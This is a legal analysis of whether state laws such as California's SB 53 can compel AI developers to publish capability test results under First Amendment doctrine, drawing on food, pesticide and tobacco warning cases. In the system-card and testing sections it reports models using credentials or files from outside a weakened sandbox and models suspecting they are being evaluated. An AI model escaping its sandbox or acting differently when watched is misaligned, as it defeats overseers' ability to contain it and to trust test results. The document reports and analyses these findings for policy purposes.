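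SB 53 also ties disclosure more closely to regulation than AB 2013 does. Bernal was reassured that AB 2013 showed no plan to regulate models based on what developers disclosed. Because SB 53 binds large developers to the frameworks they publish, a company could argue that California is using compelled speech to control how developers build and release models. The state would answer that it is regulating safety precautions, which are conduct, and that developers choose their own commitments. That answer is fairly strong for a promise to tighten security, but weaker for a promise about which questions a model will refuse to answer, because a developer could call those refusals its own editorial choices.

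## Are capability test results "purely factual and uncontroversial"?

A required disclosure qualifies for the lenient Zauderer test only if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A capability test result has a good chance of meeting that condition if the developer can explain how it ran the test, but most conclusions about risk probably don't meet it. The Supreme Court has never defined the phrase, so lower courts have had to interpret it in cases about mobile phones, fried food, weedkiller, minerals and cigarettes.

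Judges have used "factual" to mean that a statement is literally true, that it doesn't mislead, or that it isn't an opinion. They have used "uncontroversial" to mean that nobody seriously disputes the statement's accuracy, that scientists agree on the underlying question, or that the subject doesn't divide people politically. The choice of meaning can decide a case. For example, everyone might accept that a model answered 70 of 100 virology questions correctly, while experts argue about whether the score matters and politicians argue about whether AI is dangerous.

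### True statements that mislead

In the Ninth Circuit's *CTIA* (2019), a wireless trade association challenged a Berkeley ordinance that made phone shops give customers a short notice. The notice said that phones must meet federal guidelines on exposure to radio-frequency radiation "to assure safety", that carrying a connected phone in a pocket or bra might exceed those guidelines, and that the manual explained safe use. The court checked the notice sentence by sentence, found each one true, and let the ordinance stand.

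The trade association correctly pointed out that nobody had proved phone radiation dangerous. The federal regulator had set its limits about 50 times below the level that harmed laboratory animals, and had said that a phone exceeding them isn't necessarily unsafe. The court thought this was irrelevant, because the regulator had known it and still required manufacturers to tell customers how to stay within the limits.

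The court accepted that a statement can be "literally true but nonetheless misleading", but didn't think Berkeley's notice was misleading. Judge Michelle Friedland, dissenting in *CTIA*, argued that customers don't read a notice one sentence at a time. She thought they would take the whole notice to mean that carrying a phone in a pocket is unsafe, which Berkeley had not tried to prove.

Later panels moved towards her approach. *Cal. Chamber of Com. v. CERT* (2022) concerned acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some foods when they are fried, roasted or baked. A California law called Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people about chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer", including those that cause cancer only in animals. Rodents developed tumours from acrylamide only at about 500 times the average American's daily intake, and California conceded that it did not know whether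 the chemical causes cancer in humans. In a survey, shoppers took the warning to mean that the food would increase their own risk of cancer. The Ninth Circuit agreed with the trial judge that the warning was probably misleading, and upheld an order blocking new lawsuits to enforce the warning requirement against food companies.

Judge Danielle Forrest, who questioned California's lawyer in the xAI appeal, dissented at an earlier stage of the acrylamide case when two colleagues partly suspended the order. She thought the businesses had raised serious questions about whether the state could compel the warning. That vote is better evidence of her views than a question at oral argument, though a cancer warning is much easier to challenge than a list of data sources.

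An AI law could repeat California's mistake with the word "known". Suppose a state required a developer to announce that its model "has dangerous biological capabilities" whenever the model scored above 60 on a virology test. The announcement would be true under the statute, but readers would take it to mean much more than a test score. Requiring the developer to publish the score itself would avoid this problem.

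### Capability is not risk

The Ninth Circuit's *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023) concerned the same California law, as applied to glyphosate, the main ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) had classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic" to humans. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and regulators in other countries disagreed. California proposed a series of wordings for the warning, and the courts rejected all of them.

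The last version of the warning dropped the claim that California knew glyphosate to cause cancer, reported IARC's classification, and added that the EPA and other authorities had found glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer. It also said that many factors affect a person's "potential risk" and directed readers to a website for more information. The court accepted that each sentence might be true but ruled 2–1 against the warning because it still conveyed that glyphosate was unsafe and implied that scientists were evenly divided.

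The court also thought the word "risk" was misleading. Scientists call a chemical a hazard if it can cause cancer at some level of exposure, however unrealistic. The risk is the likelihood that it will cause cancer at the levels people actually encounter. IARC had assessed only the hazard, and no regulator had found a risk.

A capability evaluation is like a hazard assessment because it measures what a model can do when asked, not how likely anyone is to ask or to succeed in the laboratory afterwards. Under the glyphosate ruling, a state therefore has good reason to describe the scores it requires as measures of capability, and a developer has a good argument against any rule that presents them as measures of risk.

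The current laws are vulnerable to that argument. They require test results only as "the results" of catastrophic risk assessments, so a reader could easily mistake a virology score for an estimate of the chance of an epidemic. The developer can prevent the misunderstanding by writing that the test measured only capability. California's food companies had less freedom, because they risked expensive lawsuits if they departed from the state's standard wording.

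### Who has to agree?

In the acrylamide case, the Ninth Circuit found the warning controversial because of a "robust disagreement by reputable scientific sources". Three bodies, including IARC and the EPA, had linked acrylamide to human cancer with varying confidence. The American Cancer Society, the National Cancer Institute and an epidemiologist who had reviewed 56 studies found no consistent evidence linking acrylamide in the diet to cancer. The judges declined to define "controversial" because they thought this warning would meet any definition.

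In the glyphosate case, the court explained that "uncontroversial" doesn't mean unanimous, but found that IARC was essentially alone in its view. It considered the warning controversial because the businesses disagreed with it and most of the scientific authorities sided with the businesses. A company's disagreement was apparently not enough by itself.

In dissent, Judge Mary Schroeder pointed out that every safety warning conflicts with a manufacturer's aim of selling more products, so a conflict with the company's message can't be a reliable sign of controversy. She also warned that companies have paid for studies to create doubt about whether their products are harmful. The majority thought this concern might have some merit but saw no sign that anyone had manufactured the glyphosate dispute.

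The concern is more serious for AI. Developers employ many of the people who know most about their models, and outside researchers often need a developer's permission to test a model thoroughly. A company could therefore fairly easily create a credible scientific dispute about its own model. A judge would also have trouble counting the authorities on each side, because no body is as authoritative on AI risk as the EPA is on pesticides.

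But scientific disagreement affects a test score less than it affects a warning. The Proposition 65 acrylamide warnings failed because they required businesses to state a disputed claim about cancer. If California had instead required potato chip manufacturers to print the amount of acrylamide in each bag, scientists who disagreed about cancer could still have agreed on the measurement. Similarly, a developer can report that its model answered 70 of 100 questions correctly without making any claim about epidemics.

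After *NIFLA*, challengers argued that even an accurate statement is controversial if it concerns a politically divisive subject. The Ninth Circuit rejected the broadest version of that argument in the Berkeley phone case, saying that a fact is not controversial just because it is connected to a controversial issue. It read *NIFLA* as a case about forcing clinics to deliver a message that conflicted with their mission.

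That reading could produce odd results for AI developers. A company that regularly warns about AI catastrophe can hardly argue that reporting dangerous capabilities conflicts with its mission, while one that publicly dismisses such fears could argue this more plausibly. If judges gave much weight to the speaker's view, the same reporting duty might be lawful for one developer and not for its competitor.

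Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be unofficially distinguishing disclosures that portray a product as harmful from those that explain how it works, and treating the first kind with more suspicion. This fits the cases fairly well, but a capability score could fall into either category. A high score on a virology test is evidence to a pharmaceutical company that the model is useful, and to everyone else that it might be dangerous.

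### Frightening facts

The cigarette litigation helps answer the objection that dangerous-capability results alarm people. The FDA's new warnings combined text about smoking with realistic pictures of disease. Tobacco companies called them "provocative and misleading" in R.J. Reynolds' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2024), but the Fifth Circuit had already upheld them against a free speech challenge. The court concluded that "images can be factual", as quoted in 600 Camp's blog post *No, Big Tobacco* (2024). The D.C. Circuit, however, rejected an earlier set of pictures in 2012 because it did not think them purely factual or uncontroversial, according to Midpage's *R J Reynolds Tobacco v. FDA* (2024).

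The Fifth Circuit also gave a more useful definition of "uncontroversial" than the Ninth Circuit has. A factual statement qualifies if nobody disputes its truth in good faith on scientific or evidentiary grounds, and if it isn't an integral part of a live political or moral debate. A model's score on a virology test should meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet because people do argue about AI danger, but they argue mostly about forecasts and regulation, and few dispute whether a particular model answered a particular set of questions.

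In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the postponement of the FDA's rule requiring new pictures on cigarette packets, because the agency had probably exceeded its powers by requiring warnings other than the nine Congress wrote. Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026) adds that a parallel case is before the Eleventh Circuit. The August ruling rested on the statute, so it left the court's earlier free speech reasoning in place.

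A state should not rely too heavily on that reasoning for AI. Scientists agree that smoking causes the diseases in the pictures, but no one has comparable evidence that a given score on a virology test leads to epidemics. The tobacco ruling supports publishing alarming facts, but not turning them into a warning about what will happen.

A California case may soon provide a closer comparison. In October 2026, the technology trade group NetChoice challenged AB 56, which requires mental health warnings on social media (Bilyk 2026, *No 1st Amend exception for CA*). NetChoice argues that the law forces platforms to act as a "mouthpiece" for the government (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*). A ruling could clarify how much scientific disagreement is acceptable when a state requires a warning about a digital product.

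### Words that imply blame

*National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015) concerned a law about gold, tin, tantalum and tungsten, whose trade helped to finance armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some companies had to state on their websites that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The D.C. Circuit ruled against that requirement by two votes to one.

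The majority reasoned mainly that Zauderer covers only advertising and labels at the point of sale. If other courts adopted that view, a system card on a website would rarely qualify, however factual it was. The Ninth Circuit has applied Zauderer more widely, but in its glyphosate opinion it acknowledged that several of its judges had objected, including Jacqueline Nguyen, who later wrote *Sanchez*.

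The D.C. Circuit also thought the required phrase was neither factual nor uncontroversial. The court reasoned that minerals don't fight wars, so calling a product "not conflict free" is a metaphor implying that its manufacturer is partly responsible for a war. The government replied that the statute defined the phrase precisely. The court did not think a definition was enough, because a legislature could then define "fair trade" and require companies to say that their products were not fair trade.

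A state could make the same mistake by defining an "unsafe model" as one that scores above 85 and making developers use that label. The current laws avoid this because developers choose their own thresholds and wording.

The majority found the line between fact and opinion hard to draw. It observed that a writer can make many opinions look like facts by deleting "in my opinion". It also asked when a court should decide whether something is a fact, since accepted facts can change. For example, federal regulators in the 1970s stopped the egg industry from advertising that eggs do not raise cholesterol, but by 2015 a federal advisory committee had found no appreciable relationship between dietary and blood cholesterol.

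A dated test result mostly avoids that problem. "The model scored 70 in October 2026 with this set of prompts" will remain true even if someone finds prompts in November that raise the score to 85, but those new prompts might disprove the claim that "the model cannot help a novice make a virus."

Judge Sri Srinivasan, dissenting, read "purely factual and uncontroversial" to mean little more than factual and accurate. Under that reading, an accurately reported capability score would easily pass. The majority objected that this makes "uncontroversial" redundant. That is a fair point about the wording, but it leaves judges without a clear idea of what else the word should mean.

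### A system card, line by line

Anthropic's November 2026 material on its model Claude Mythos 5.2 contains both measurements and judgements. Help Net Security summarised it that month in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. In one test, the testers deliberately weakened the sandbox, the environment meant to isolate the model from other systems. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios. Anthropic judged the overall risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour to be low.

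Anthropic can publish whatever it likes about its model, so the legal question is whether a state could require it to make each statement. The table paraphrases the reported findings. It also includes three invented statements, marked with an asterisk, that are similar to those system cards often contain.

| Statement | Kind | Purely factual? | Uncontroversial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios | Test result | Yes, with an account of the scenarios | Probably |
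| The testers had weakened the sandbox | Method | Yes | Yes |
| The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5 | Test result | Yes, if the tests were comparable | Probably |
| The model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models | Test result | Mostly, though someone must decide what counts as suspicion | Probably |
| This makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict | Risk judgement | Doubtful | Probably, but experts could disagree |
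| The risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour is low | Risk judgement | No | No |
| 3.1% is below the 5% at which the company's framework calls for a stronger sandbox* | Threshold finding | Yes | Probably |
| The model would not substantially help a novice attacker* | Threshold finding | No | No |
| The company will monitor internal use more closely from January* | Planned mitigation | Only as a statement of present intentions | Probably |

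**Method statements** are the safest. They report what the testers did, and a reader can agree that the testers weakened a sandbox without accepting any theory of AI risk. They also protect the results from being called misleading, because a reader who saw only "3.1 percent" might think the model escapes its normal working environment in about three of every hundred tasks.

**Threshold findings** vary widely in how factual they are. Comparing a result of 3.1 with a threshold of 5 is arithmetic, even though choosing 5 required judgement. The developer made that choice itself, so the state isn't forcing it to adopt a disputed standard. The statement about a novice attacker is more open to dispute because "substantially" has no unit, and two careful experts could apply it to the same evidence and disagree. A state that asks only whether a model has crossed a threshold may therefore get a fact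 from one developer and an opinion from another.

Anthropic did rate the risk as "low," but attributing the rating to Anthropic doesn't make the rating itself a fact. California's glyphosate warnings accurately reported IARC's classification, and they still failed. The comparison isn't exact, because the weedkiller companies had to repeat a conclusion they rejected, whereas a developer would publish its own. The developer couldn't say that the state had chosen the answer, but it could still complain about having to form and publish an opinion on a disputed subject, which was the Ninth Circuit's objection in *NetChoice*.

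A developer could easily state its **planned mitigation** truthfully, since it knows its own plans. But requiring this statement is risky because *Sanchez* treated statements about how a company should respond to future risk as outside commercial speech. A judge might therefore never reach the *Zauderer* test.

### How one model can have several true scores

Even the figures in the table are open to argument. If each model had faced 1,000 scenarios, the difference between 3.1 and 3.3 percent would be two scenarios, which chance could easily explain. The fall from 39 percent would be far too large for chance to explain in a test of that size.

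The misbehavior rate also depends on which scenarios the developer chooses. Suppose the model misbehaved in 31 of 1,000 scenarios, and the developer then added 1,000 more with no tempting files nearby. If the model behaved well in all the new ones, its rate would fall from 3.1 percent to about 1.6 percent without any change in the model.

Scores also depend on elicitation, or how hard testers try to draw out an ability. Testers can give a model more time, better instructions, search tools or several attempts at each question. They can also remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The same model could have three accurate scores on a virology test: 55 when it refuses many of the questions, 70 once testers remove its refusals, and 82 when they also let it search scientific papers.

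A real example comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests general reasoning rather than dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). A competitor that scored 80 percent with the standard setup would look worse than Astra to a reader who saw only the first figure, and better to one who saw only the second.

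The right figure depends on what the reader wants to know. A customer comparing products may prefer the standard setup because it treats every model alike. Someone worried about attacks wants to know what a determined person could get out of the model, which favours thorough elicitation. But very thorough elicitation can overstate the danger if ordinary attackers lack the developer's expertise and access.

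A developer forced to publish its highest score might therefore compare itself to the food companies, whose warning relied on rodents that had consumed 500 times a normal human dose. The state could cite Berkeley's phone notice, which relied on exposure limits with a roughly 50-fold safety margin. The notice survived and the food warning failed because of what they told customers, not because of the size of the margin. The notice told customers about a cautious limit and called it a federal guideline, while the food warning claimed knowledge that the state didn't have. By the same logic, a score from extreme testing is factual if the report says that the testing was extreme.

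### When the model suspects a test

Elicitation can fail in a less obvious way if a model detects a test. Help Net Security reported Anthropic's view that Mythos 5.2's suspicions of being tested make its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96 percent of cases the model considered the possibility of an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

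The figure weakens the inference from good behaviour in a test to good behaviour elsewhere. It doesn't prove that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because of the test, since the model could have considered the possibility that it was being tested without acting on it. But drivers usually slow down when they notice a police car, so their speeds near police cars are poor evidence of how fast they drive on an empty road.

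A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects capability scores differently from behaviour scores. A model can't correctly answer 70 difficult virology questions just because it suspects a test, but it could answer fewer than it is able to. A high score is therefore good evidence of an ability, and a low score is weaker evidence that the ability is missing. In tests of behaviour, a low rate of misconduct needs more caution than a high one.

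This gives developers a respectable argument against having to publish some reassuring results without explanation. The "3.1 percent" figure could be literally true and still mislead people about how the model will behave in actual use. The argument is weak under the current laws, because the developer can report signs that the model recognized the test in the next sentence. It would be much stronger against a law that required a standard table of scores and allowed no comment.

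Evidence that a model suspected it was being tested also needs interpretation. A person or another model has to read the model's written reasoning and decide whether a remark such as "this may be a test" counts as suspicion. Two evaluators could reach different totals from the same transcripts. Courts accept many measurements that involve some classification, including accident statistics, so the need for interpretation shouldn't make the result an opinion if the developer explains how it counted.

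### Is a result with its conditions simply a fact?

A state's best answer to all these disputes is that experts can agree that a result occurred while disagreeing about what it means. The statement "The model scored 70 on these questions, with refusals removed and one attempt at each" is true whether the reader finds the score alarming or unimportant. The Berkeley ruling supports this answer because the court checked whether each sentence was true and didn't require proof that phones are dangerous.

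The glyphosate ruling is the main obstacle. California kept adding context to its warning, but the court still found the overall message wrong. A developer could argue that a page of accurate virology scores would similarly lead the public to believe that its model is a weapon.

Several differences favour the state. The weedkiller companies had to display a state-written product warning about a disputed conclusion. An AI developer reports its own measurement in its own words, and can add that a written test leaves out most of the difficulty of laboratory work. The Ninth Circuit considered the freedom to choose or add wording important in both of its earlier cases. It helped Berkeley that shops could put other information on the same sheet, and it hurt California that food companies could not safely alter the cancer warning.

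The answer has limits. No summary can list every condition, and a developer might leave out the one that matters most. A vague statute could also leave the developer unsure how much context the state expects. And the answer works only for results, because "the risk is low" is still an opinion even when the developer discloses the test conditions behind it.

### Does choosing the test already take a side?

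A developer could object that even a bare number conveys the state's opinion. A legislature asks for virology scores because it thinks AI might help someone start an epidemic, and readers will understand that. New York restaurants made much the same objection to posting calorie counts.

The objection is too broad, because every disclosure law selects some facts and ignores others. Courts upheld New York City's calorie disclosures and California's carbon emissions disclosures, even though both governments had chosen facts they thought mattered. In the Berkeley case, the trade association complained that the word "radiation" would frighten customers, but the court rejected that argument because the word was the correct technical term and the federal regulator used it too.

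*X Corp.* is better authority for the objection, because the Ninth Circuit was troubled by the politically charged categories California had picked. Catastrophic risk is also a state-defined category. Unlike a hate speech policy, though, a virology score doesn't reveal a developer's view of what speech is acceptable. The current AI laws also let developers choose their own tests, so they would struggle to blame the state for the impression the results give.

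A future law that named particular tests would be easier to challenge. If a state required scores for designing viruses but not for designing vaccines, the developer could argue that the law made its model look more dangerous than useful. That argument shouldn't defeat the law, because the developer could publish the vaccine score too, but a judge who already doubted the state's motives might see the choice of tests as confirming those doubts.

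The name of the test could matter more than the selection. A "bioterrorism assistance score" implies that the developer assists terrorists, even if the statute defines the term as the number of correct answers to 100 questions. A "virology test score" reports the same number without that implication. A judge could reasonably treat the bioterrorism label like "conflict free" and the virology score like a calorie count.

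## Can the state show a sufficient interest and a close enough fit?

Even if a virology score is purely factual, the state has to justify making a developer publish it. It probably can under the Central Hudson test, if it chooses an interest that its evidence supports. There is fairly good evidence that developers' own reports leave things out, but very little that mandatory reports make anyone safer.

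### Why curiosity isn't enough

Two Second Circuit rulings on Vermont labelling laws show that a state needs more than consumer curiosity to justify compelled disclosure. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), the court ruled against a law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. Many shoppers wanted the information, but Vermont did not claim that the hormone made milk unsafe, and the court held that their curiosity alone could not justify the law. Five years later, in *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell*, the court upheld labels telling buyers that certain lamps contained mercury and how to dispose of them. Those labels served Vermont's goal of keeping mercury out of the environment.

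Satisfying curiosity is not a sufficient state interest, because somebody is curious about almost every fact a company knows, and a state could use that interest to demand almost anything. Koh accepted this rule in *Stolfi* but found that Oregon wanted drug price reports to help buyers negotiate. Drug manufacturers know far more about their prices than buyers do, and she held that the state has a substantial interest in narrowing that gap. Oregon was also a large buyer itself, and its health authority spent more than $1.3 billion in 2022 on prescription drugs for people in its Medicaid and children's health programmes.

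A state defending an AI law should therefore identify a decision that the information would improve, rather than rely on curiosity about how much a model knows about viruses. For example, a university could use the model's score on a test of that knowledge to decide whether to give students a version without biology filters.

### Four interests a state could assert

Preventing deception is the safest interest for a state to assert, because the Supreme Court relied on it in *Zauderer* and *Milavetz*. But the state needs evidence of misleading statements, which California lacked in *Sanchez* and a state defending an AI law may lack too.

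*Stolfi* supports a state interest in informing buyers, and that interest fits reporting a model's sandbox results better than reporting its virology scores. A state could strengthen its case by showing that its own agencies buy AI models and use the reports to choose between them.

Courts would readily accept that the state has an interest in protecting the public from catastrophe. In *Rubin v. Coors Brewing* (1995), the Supreme Court recognised a significant interest in protecting citizens' "health, safety, and welfare", and preventing mass death would surely count as compelling. The state must also show that the danger is real. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53's first year, notes that models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Those events are good evidence of a cybersecurity danger. For biological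 weapons, the state would have to rely more on test scores and expert opinion.

The interest in informing lawmakers fits SB 53 best. According to GovAI, legislators face an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence they need. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* tied the bill to the recommendations of an expert group that the governor had convened, so California did not invent this purpose for litigation. The nearest precedent is *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Supreme Court upheld campaign finance disclosures that help voters. But legislators can be curious about anything, and they could read a report without the public seeing it. This interest would therefore work better in support of another than alone.

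### What the state has to prove

To show direct advancement, a state must prove that the harm is real and that its law will reduce that harm "to a material degree". The trial judge in *Stolfi* ruled against Oregon partly because the state had no data showing that the reports would lower drug prices. Koh reversed him because Oregon had promised only better-informed buyers, not lower prices, and she thought it common sense that publishing information about prices would inform buyers.

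The same reasoning would help a state defend an AI law, but only if the state is careful about what it claims the law achieves. If California claims that system cards prevent epidemics, it will need evidence that nobody has. It could more easily claim that they inform hospitals, security teams and legislators about what a model can do, since publishing them achieves that almost by definition. But that interest can start to look like mere curiosity, so California would have to explain how those readers can use the information. For example, a hospital can compare how often two models misuse credentials before connecting either to patient records.

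Central Hudson requires only a reasonable fit. Koh counted it in Oregon's favour that the state published the reports itself, leaving manufacturers free to tell customers whatever they liked. SB 53 requires the developer to publish its own report, which is slightly more burdensome, although the developer controls the wording.

### How good is voluntary reporting?

The state would need to show that developers don't already provide the information. Stanford's *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites in the xAI appeal, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, but the indicators and the set of companies both changed between the two years, so the fall may not mean that companies became more secretive. IBM scored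 95 and xAI 14, and this gap is better evidence for the state because it supports the legislature's finding that voluntary reporting was inconsistent. However, a low score might reflect silence about training data rather than about dangerous capabilities.

Evidence about compliance with SB 53 is mostly anecdotal. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a September 2026 allegation by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, that OpenAI released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. If the allegation is correct, it supports the state's argument about deception, because people who read the commitment would assume that the assessments existed. But it is one group's allegation about one company, and a court would want to see the documents.

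The best-documented example concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, for which the company's safety policy sets a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. It therefore matters whether the true rate is slightly below or slightly above double the earlier one.

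In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

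METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models was low in mid-July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR published a wider study the same day, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main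 benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9.

The October estimate doesn't prove that the August report was wrong, because it covers a later period and is very uncertain. The evidence of understatement is the difference between the public and private wording, which is useful to a state because it shows that the company had doubts its public readers didn't see. The difference is weaker evidence of deception, since a factor of 1.97 is literally less than two and Anthropic itself gave METR the more candid version.

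Anthropic's securities filings may help the state more. Early in November the company told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November it said it had done so, based on expected progress. A state could cite this under *Sanchez* as evidence that such information matters to investors.

A challenger would have two good replies. First, SB 53 had been in force for seven months when Anthropic published the August report, so a reporting law hadn't prevented the understatement. Second, a stronger law might not have revealed much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of that evidence could have stayed private anyway, because SB 53 lets companies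 redact trade secrets. The state could answer the first reply by arguing that a more specific requirement is justified because SB 53 requires summaries of assessments but no particular figure.

Outside review doesn't fully solve the problem either, because it depends on the developer's permission. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions, but a less cooperative company could have suppressed the review.

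### Three likely attacks

A developer could first object that the compute and revenue thresholds leave out dangerous models. Suppose a small laboratory trains a model with half the computing power of SB 53's threshold, and the model correctly answers as many virology questions as the largest models. PhRMA made a similar complaint about Oregon's law, which applied to drug manufacturers but not to other companies in the supply chain. Koh replied that governments may usually address a problem piecemeal, and that the tailoring requirement guards against too much regulation rather than too little.

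Courts can still strike down a law if its exceptions defeat its purpose. In *Coors*, the government had banned brewers from printing alcohol content on labels to keep them from competing on strength. But federal law let brewers advertise their beer's strength in much of the country, and let makers of wine and spirits print alcohol content on their labels. The Supreme Court thought the scheme irrational and struck down the ban. The gaps in the AI laws don't undermine them this way, since a large developer's score is still useful when a small laboratory publishes nothing.

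The compute threshold is easier to defend than the revenue threshold. More computing power generally produces a more capable model, but a model is no safer because its developer has less revenue. A state would have to defend the revenue threshold as a way to spare small companies the cost of reporting. The law also has another gap. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI's models, which Wiener called a mistake. Under Central Hudson, that gap is mainly a reason to amend the law, but under strict scrutiny a challenger would use it to argue that California had missed the danger it claimed to be addressing.

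A more serious objection is that reports may not change anyone's behaviour. California had studies showing that emissions reporting reduced emissions, but no comparable study of AI reports is known. Two cases suggest that AI reports might have an effect. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that the August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, or filters, that guard against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier.

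These cases suggest that publication exposes mistakes to criticism and may prompt companies to look for them. Courts let states rely on anecdotes, even from other places, so the cases would carry some weight. But they come from Anthropic, which reports unusually willingly, and nobody has shown that writing the report led it to find the gap. The state would be safer claiming that mandatory reports will provide better information than claiming that they will reduce accidents.

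Finally, challengers could argue that the state could test models itself and publish the results. That would work reasonably well for a released model that anyone can use, but badly for tests that require removing a model's refusals, which usually need the developer's help. Even with exceptional access, METR worked from records and interviews, did not try the unreleased models, and had to accept that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. A state with legal powers could demand more, but forcing a company to hand over an unreleased model is arguably more intrusive than requiring it to report its scores. Under Central Hudson, the mere possibility of state testing shouldn't defeat a reporting duty.

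### When is a report too burdensome?

The leading Ninth Circuit case is *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* (2019). San Francisco required certain advertisements for sugary drinks to carry a warning that the drinks contribute to obesity, diabetes and tooth decay. The warning had to fill at least 20 percent of the advertisement, although the city's own evidence indicated that half that size would work. An eleven-judge panel held that the city had not justified the burden on the advertisers' speech, and ordered the trial court to block the law. The panel did not need to decide whether the warning was factual.

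A capability report is much less intrusive, because a page on a developer's website doesn't take space away from the company's own message. But the case suggests that a state would struggle to justify requiring a fifty-page report if its own survey found that readers learn as much from a five-page summary.

The cost of compliance matters mainly if it makes a company say less, for example by withholding a model and everything it would have published about it. As Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology points out, the Supreme Court's concern is whether a disclosure requirement discourages protected speech.

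No public figure for the cost of a capability report is known, but METR's study allows a rough estimate. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is 27.5 person-weeks. The table assumes each employee costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, and compares the total cost with the $500 million revenue threshold.

| Assumed effort | Person-weeks a year | Yearly cost | Share of $500m revenue |
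|---|---|---|---|
| Same as METR's study, once a year | 27.5 | About $0.26m | 0.05% |
| Ten times as much, once a year | 275 | About $2.6m | 0.5% |
| Ten times as much, every three months | 1,100 | About $10.6m | 2.1% |

The larger estimates multiply METR's effort by ten because METR studied one subject in depth, while a developer has to cover several. These estimates are probably too high for the reports SB 53 requires. Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages, and the company issues one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). But the law requires only summaries of assessments that a developer makes under its own framework.

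The table leaves out the cost of running the tests. The law adds little to that cost for a developer that already tests its models. Cost looks like a weak objection for a large developer under the current laws. A law that required new laboratory trials with human volunteers could be far more expensive, and the state would need to explain why cheaper written tests weren't enough.

### Could a narrow mandate survive strict scrutiny?

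The state could, but it would more likely lose. Laws occasionally pass the test. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld, 5–4, a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money. The candidate objected that Florida still let campaign committees ask for money and candidates write thank-you notes to donors. The majority replied that a state needn't address every aspect of a problem at once. That reasoning would help a state defend its compute threshold.

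Suppose a state required developers to publish only the results of specified virology and cybersecurity tests on models they release to the public, with the test conditions and any comment they wished to add. Preventing mass casualties is a compelling interest. The dispute would be about whether something less burdensome would work, and the state would need a record on each alternative:

- **Voluntary reports:** a count of how many covered models came out without these particular results, taken from the developers' own system cards. A general transparency score wouldn't be specific enough.
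- **State testing:** evidence from people who have tried to test models without the developer's help, showing which dangerous abilities they missed.
- **Filing the results with the state alone:** examples of hospitals, software companies or other outsiders who took precautions because they had seen a published result.

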